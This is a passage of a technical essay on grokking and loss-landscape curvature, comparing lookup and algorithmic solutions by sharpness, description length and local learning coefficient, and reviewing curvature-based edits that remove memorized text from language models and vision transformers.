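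Harwani uses the same construction to explain why SAM speeds up grokking. Near a minimum, SAM acts as if a curvature h were h(1 + γh), where γ grows with the SAM radius. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 1, gradient descent can stay at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is up to 20, but SAM can stay only if that eigenvalue is below 4. A lookup network whose largest eigenvalue is between 4 and 20 would be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, so SAM could help training leave the lookup network sooner.

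This explanation has two weaknesses in the case with 1,000 examples. First, when both networks have the same r, the rule network's largest eigenvalue is at least 35 times the lookup network's, so SAM would push training away from the rule first. Second, the lookup network's curvature lies between 4 and 20 only when r is between about 0.03 and 0.07 or between about 63 and 141. The sum of its squared weights is at least 190,000 in the lower range and more than a billion in the upper one. Weight decay favors r = 0.23, where the sum is 39,000, so it would not bring the network into either range.

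### Counting the bits

To extend the example to description length, we look at all the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In the lookup network, each example affects a separate set of weights, so the Hessian has 1,000 eigenvalues of 22/1,000 = 0.022, which add up to 22. In the rule network, each unit's weights affect about 250 examples. For each unit, the four weights that act the same way on all of these examples (the outgoing weight, the bias and the weights from the two relevant numbers) share one direction with an eigenvalue of about 1.0. The weights from the 18 irrelevant numbers each give an eigenvalue of about 0.25. The rule network therefore has about 4 eigenvalues of 1.0 and 72 of 0.25, which also add up to 22.

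Sending the weights' coordinate along a direction with eigenvalue λ takes ½ log₂(λ/c) bits, where c depends on the required precision. If the weights lie in a range of length 2, c is twice the rise in loss that we allow along each direction.

| | Lookup network | Rule network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 1,000 | 4 |
| Sum of squared weights | 382,000 | 16 |
| Trace | 22 | about 22 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.022 | about 1.0 |
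| Directions with curvature | 1,000 | about 76 |
| Bits at c = 0.0001 | about 3,900 | about 430 |
| Bits at c = 0.02 | about 70 | about 140 |

The trace does not distinguish the two networks, and the lookup network appears 45 times flatter by its largest eigenvalue. The bit count is nine times lower for the rule network at high precision, but two times lower for the lookup network at low precision. Any flatness measure that leaves out precision can therefore rank the two solutions incorrectly.

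The low-precision result is misleading, however, because the 70 bits do not describe a working lookup table. At c = 0.02, each direction of the lookup network may move by about 0.95, which can change the output on its example by up to 4.5, although the labels are only 1 and −1. Each such change has little effect on the average loss because it affects only one example in a thousand, but the same happens to all 1,000 examples. In the quadratic approximation, the average loss would rise by about 3.3, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 0.5.

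For a fair comparison, we can allow the same total rise in loss for both networks. If rounding may raise the loss by 0.01 on average, the lookup network takes about 4,300 bits to encode and the rule network about 320. The lookup network looks flat because each of its weights matters to a single example. Its code must still include all of those weights, whereas the rule network's code includes only a few, which every example depends on.

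### Is the algorithm in a sharp region?

Shared weights may also explain why researchers disagree about where the circle algorithm lies in the loss landscape. In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (March 2026), Acharya and Dhakal proposed that the algorithm lies in a sharp region and memorization in a broad, flat one. They reason that the algorithm depends on waves that must cancel precisely, so small errors in its weights ruin it, while a network can store a lookup table in very many ways.

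On this view, grokking is delayed because training can't stay in the sharp region at first. AdamW divides each weight's step by √v + ε, where v is a running average of its squared gradients and ε is a small constant. This changes the limit on curvature from 2/η to roughly (2/η)(√v + ε). After memorization the gradients are small, so v and the limit are low. Fluctuations in the gradients gradually raise v until the limit is high enough for the network to settle in the sharp region.

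Acharya and Dhakal studied small networks with two hidden layers. At p = 41, where the delay was longest, the sharpness at the generalizing solution was 721 times the initial limit. This ratio is a poor measure of how sharp the solution is, because they calculated the initial limit from ε alone, as if v were zero. With Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and their learning rate of 0.0001, the initial limit would be 0.0002, and 721 times that is only 0.14. The ratio also doesn't compare the algorithm's sharpness with that of the memorizing solution.

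They also tested whether noise of equal strength in every direction could replace AdamW. The noise raised the accuracy of networks trained with SGD to about 60 to 80 percent but never produced full generalization. This suggests that random movement alone isn't enough to find the algorithm, although the result may depend on the optimizer as much as on the noise.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) instead describes the zero-loss solutions as narrow ravines joined to wide valleys, and places the algorithm in a wide valley that the weights reach by a random walk. If a direct path takes n steps, a random walk over the same distance takes about n² steps. This fits simulations in which memorization took about a thousand steps and generalization about a million, but the argument assumes that the paths to memorization and generalization are equally long.

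The two views are compatible if they refer to different directions. In the worked example, the rule network has much higher curvature than the lookup network along its steepest direction, but far fewer of its directions have any curvature. In a weight space with room for both networks, the rule network would have the larger local volume, provided the tolerance is small enough to keep the outputs correct. It would therefore count as sharp by its largest eigenvalue but wide by its volume.

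### Description length through the jump

Measurements of description length in trained networks mostly agree with the worked example. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how far they could compress small transformers during training. They replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, rounded the results, and searched for the settings that gave the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a set tolerance. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from ordinary compression, which mostly contain random leftovers from the starting weights.

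File sizes rose while the networks memorized and fell when they generalized. Without regularization, the files stayed large and the networks never generalized. The same pattern appeared at several tolerances. This is the most direct evidence that the algorithm has a shorter description than the stored table, but the result is partly due to the training method. DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights and a penalty that favors simple matrices, both of which make a network easier to compress. With a cruder method that only rounds the weights, the rise and fall did not appear in networks trained with weight decay alone on addition and subtraction. Even the smallest files were too large to give a non-vacuous bound on test error.

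DeMoss and colleagues argue that the length of the weight vector cannot replace such a measure, because a small weight can still hold many bits if its exact value matters.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found a similar fall in a transformer with 48 layers trained on subtraction with p = 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by size and estimated the length of the shortest program that could produce the resulting pattern. The estimate fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalize. Weight decay can't produce this fall just by shrinking all the weights in proportion, because that doesn't change their order, which determines the groups. But the method doesn't show whether the network still works with its weights reduced to four values, so it is weaker evidence about description length than DeMoss and colleagues' files.

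The local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how fast the local volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, gives a further check. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports LLC estimates for two-layer networks with p = 53, averaged over 100 random seeds. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. The Hessian's trace rose and fell with it until the network had generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace rose again, with no change in accuracy. The trace alone would have suggested that the network was becoming more complex, when the LLC indicated that it was becoming simpler.

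The paper's theory doesn't establish that the algorithm has the lower LLC, however. At p = 53 with 1,024 hidden units, its formulas give between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for the generalizing one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorization formula treats the hidden layer's weights as fixed. The generalizing value also assumes that every hidden unit does something different, and it would be lower if many units were redundant. In the experiments, networks of all widths generalized, but wider ones ended with higher LLCs, so they were not just a smaller solution with idle units added.

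*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a 2025 estimate by other researchers, who found that generalizing solutions occupy a much larger region of weight space than memorizing ones. They found no bottleneck between the two regions, yet networks trained with AdamW stayed in the memorizing region for a long time. The difference in volume may therefore help explain which solution training ends at, but it doesn't explain when training reaches it.

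## Lookup or algorithm in language models

A language model can hold a lookup table and an algorithm at once, whereas a modular-addition network ends up relying on one or the other. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the AI research company Goodfire, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly the whole first Harry Potter book from its opening words. The model can also answer questions about texts not in its training data. We therefore need to ask which of its weights serve lookup, which serve reusable algorithms, and whether curvature separates them.

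### Curvature around a single example

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured the curvature of the loss on each training image with respect to its pixels, with the weights held fixed. They moved the pixels slightly in random directions, recorded how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changed, and averaged the result over all training epochs.

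The images with the highest scores were often mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual. Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-scoring images in CIFAR-100 belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels, which no general rule can fit. Garg and colleagues also mislabeled some CIFAR-10 images on purpose. A random mislabeled image scored higher than a random correctly labeled one 97.4 percent of the time when they mislabeled 1 percent of the images, and 92.9 percent of the time when they mislabeled 10 percent.

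They also compared their scores with those of Feldman and Zhang, who define memorization of an image as the increase in a network's chance of labeling it correctly when the image is in the training set. Estimating this required training thousands of networks, while the curvature scores required only one. The cosine similarity between the two lists was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean that they were exactly proportional. Nearly all the scores are positive, so even unrelated lists would have a similarity above zero, which makes these figures weaker evidence of agreement. Because confidence lowers curvature, a high average curvature over training may partly reflect how long the network took to learn the image.

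The link between curvature and memorization is weaker in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports that average input curvature indicates how much a diffusion model memorizes overall, but a single image's curvature does not predict how often the model copies it.

### What averaging does to rare directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged the curvature with respect to the weights over many examples. They found the opposite, that memorized data relies more on the flatter directions.

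Both findings can be true because the curvature of an average loss is the average of the curvatures for each example. Suppose one weight direction affects the loss on only one example in 1,000, and the curvature for that example is 100. The average curvature along this direction is 100/1,000 = 0.1. If another direction affects every example with curvature 5, its average curvature is 5. The first direction is 20 times sharper than the second for the one example it affects, but 50 times flatter on average.

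Removing a direction means changing the weights' coordinate along it from 1 to 0. In the quadratic approximation, removing the rare direction raises the loss on its one example by 50, which destroys the memory, but raises the average loss by only 0.05. Removing the shared direction raises the loss on every example by 2.5. Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel in the average", but the curvature they measure is never negative, so it cannot cancel.

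A network can memorize a great deal even when average curvature is low. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that networks trained with SAM, which favors flat regions, are more vulnerable than those trained with SGD to attacks that determine whether a given example was in the training set.

### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo and colleagues needed the whole range of curvatures, not just the largest eigenvalue, to find the flat directions of a language model. The Hessian is too large to write out even for one weight matrix, so they used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which replaces the weight matrix's block of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices.

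Let a be the vector of activations entering the weight matrix, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC uses the averages

A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

Each eigenvector v of A is a pattern of inputs, and each eigenvector u of G is a pattern of outputs. The component uvᵀ of the weight matrix responds to v by outputting u. Its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, so the curvature is high when the input pattern is common and strong and the output pattern has a large effect on the loss. The labels for the gradients come from the model's own predictions, so the method needs only ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens.

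According to *AI Engram* (2026), K-FAC assumes that layers are independent and that, within a layer, the input activations are independent of the output gradients. The second assumption is doubtful for memorized text. Suppose that an input pattern appears with strength 1 on one token in 1,000, and that the squared gradient along some output pattern is 100 on those tokens and zero elsewhere. The true average curvature is 0.1, but K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 0.001, by the average squared gradient, 0.1, and gets 0.0001. K-FAC can therefore make lookup directions look even flatter than they are.

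Merullo and colleagues studied OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens from its training text, produced the next 48 exactly. They ordered the input patterns by curvature and compared how strongly the patterns responded to memorized text and to other text. At layer 22 of the model with 7 billion weights, the flattest half of the patterns responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text, and the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. These differences are moderate, so both kinds of text activate patterns across the whole range of curvatures, but in different proportions.

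They also trained vision transformers on ImageNet with random labels on 10 percent of the images. In the last layer, the top tenth of the patterns responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labeled images as to the memorized ones. Stronger weight decay generally made the separation clearer, which fits its role in grokking.

### Removing the flattest components

If the flat components mainly serve lookup, removing them should erase memorized text and leave most other abilities intact. Merullo and colleagues kept just enough of a weight matrix's highest-curvature components to reach a set share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 for A and 5 and 1 for G, the four components have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1, which add up to 66. Keeping 60 percent of the total leaves only the first component, and keeping 90 percent leaves the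 first two.

The edit to the language model changed three of its 32 layers and kept 60 percent of the curvature. The paper compares this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses known memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other edit uses the singular value decomposition, which sorts a matrix's components by how strongly they amplify their inputs and requires no data.

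| 7-billion-weight model | Recites training passages | Recites famous quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the curvature edit added about 0.18 nats per token. The edit removed most of the quotations, even though the researchers had not used them to train or tune any of the methods. This suggests that different memorized passages use the same flat part of the spectrum.

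The evidence for sorting the weights by curvature is weaker, because the singular value edit did about as well on this model. The curvature edit did better on a model with 1 billion weights, where 27.7 percent of the quotations remained, compared with 39.6 percent after the singular value edit. The method is also not entirely unsupervised, because choosing the layers and the share of curvature to keep required passages already known to be memorized.

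The vision results are more striking. Before the edit, the vision transformer gave the random label it had been trained on for 81.6 percent of the mislabeled images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5 percent and gave the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Accuracy on validation images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for a network trained without random labels. The singular value edit suppressed the random labels equally well, but recovered fewer true ones (58.9 percent) and raised validation accuracy only to 67.8 percent. The gains in true labels and validation accuracy are good evidence that the network had learned the general task and that memorization was interfering with it.

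### A test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, applied the same idea to small networks, where they could compute each layer's curvature matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels until it fit all the training data. They then kept only the steepest directions of one layer at a time.

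In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions gave near-maximum accuracy on ordinary images but less than 30 percent accuracy on noise images. Ordinary images contributed most to the steep directions and noise images mainly to the flat ones, as the averaging argument predicts. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, so keeping only the steep directions did not separate them.

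The result was less clear when Bernstein and colleagues instead gave 10 percent of the photographs wrong labels. The ratio between the contributions of correct and mislabeled examples stayed constant from the steepest directions to the flattest, probably because a mislabeled photograph contains the same shapes and textures as the others and so uses the same features. Keeping the steep directions still recovered some of the true labels. But when the researchers computed the curvature across all layers, they found a clear separation only if they left the mislabeled examples out of the computation, which in practice requires knowing which examples are mislabeled.

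One of their experiments bears more directly on whether language models use lookup or an algorithm. They trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. Early in training, it learned to work out unfamiliar rules from the examples. Later it memorized the rules in the training set and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the steep directions of one layer undid about half of this decline but reduced accuracy on the memorized rules. The same edit to any other layer made the network worse on both new and memorized rules. The more general computation had survived in the steep directions of that one layer, where the memorized rules had partly hidden it.

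Bernstein and colleagues note that these edits move the weights a long way, although curvature describes only small movements. Curvature alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit will work, so the edit needs testing.

### What the edited language model lost

Merullo and colleagues ran the edited 7-billion-weight model on a broad set of tests. For each kind of task, the table gives one example and the share of the original score that the model kept.

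| Task | Share of score kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | BoolQ, 86.3% to 85.4% |
| Recall of facts | 74–86% | PopQA, 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems, 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Quotations, 99.9% to 16.1% |

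In mathematics, the edit mainly damaged arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell by about a third, while its score on computer science questions hardly changed.

The gain on Boolean expressions, 12 more correct answers out of 250, is weak evidence of better reasoning. In the example that Merullo and colleagues print, the edited model reaches the right answer by wrongly evaluating "False or not True" as true and then combining it with the rest of the expression in the wrong order. It is safer to conclude that the edit did little harm to this skill.

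The model's accuracy barely changed on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds. Frequency alone can explain this, because a direction that few texts use has a low average curvature whether it serves lookup or an algorithm.

### Skills in flat directions

The same explanation may apply to arithmetic. If only one token in 1,000 requires addition, an exact addition algorithm would be as flat, averaged over all tokens, as a memorized passage that is used equally often and has the same curvature when used. Merullo and colleagues can only speculate about why arithmetic suffered. A model of this size may have memorized many sums, but the rare directions might also hold precise and sophisticated structure. For the second possibility they cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found in 2025 that language models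 add numbers using trigonometry, much as the modular-addition networks do. Nikankin and colleagues instead describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of narrow heuristics.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) corrected facts in language models while allowing the weights to move only in flat directions, meaning those with low curvature on a reference set. Other abilities declined by less than 1 percent on average. This agrees with the averaging argument, since facts are a clear case of lookup and the flat directions could store them.

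In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) taught models whole skills by confining weight changes to flat (low-curvature) directions. They estimated curvature with K-FAC on 256 samples of web text, then trained the models on about 100,000 mathematics or programming examples. The table shows results for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, after the mathematics training.

| Training | Word problems (GSM8K) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
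|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| Unrestricted | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Flat directions only | 36.9% | 32.5% |

The restricted model learned as much mathematics as the unrestricted one and forgot much less. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the larger Llama-2-7B also scored zero before training. Still, the test problems were new to the model, so the flat directions can hold skills that work on unseen problems, not just stored answers. This doesn't establish whether those skills are algorithms or collections of heuristics.

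These directions are flat only for web text, where worked mathematics is rare. If Xiao and colleagues had estimated the curvature on mathematics problems, many of the directions the trained model relies on would probably have been steep.

### What this means for flat minima

In these experiments, widely shared mechanisms depend on precise weights in relatively few directions, while lookup is spread over many directions that the average loss constrains only loosely. Harwani's two hand-built networks have the same pattern. A flatness measure based on the largest eigenvalue therefore mostly reflects the shared mechanisms, and a model could become flatter by this measure by relying less on a shared algorithm and more on lookup.

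Description length includes the bits for every direction. At the same precision, a lookup direction with curvature 0.1 takes only 2.8 fewer bits than a shared direction with curvature 5, so lookup takes more bits in total once it uses many more directions. This is consistent with the growth of Qiu and colleagues' code during repeated training on the same text.

But neither measure can identify an algorithm that the model rarely uses. Averaged over ordinary text, the algorithm's directions are about as flat as those of a memorized passage. The algorithm's directions would look steep if one measured the curvature on examples that require it, but the passage's directions would also look steep if measured on that passage. To distinguish the two, one has to test whether the same directions also produce correct answers on inputs outside the training data.
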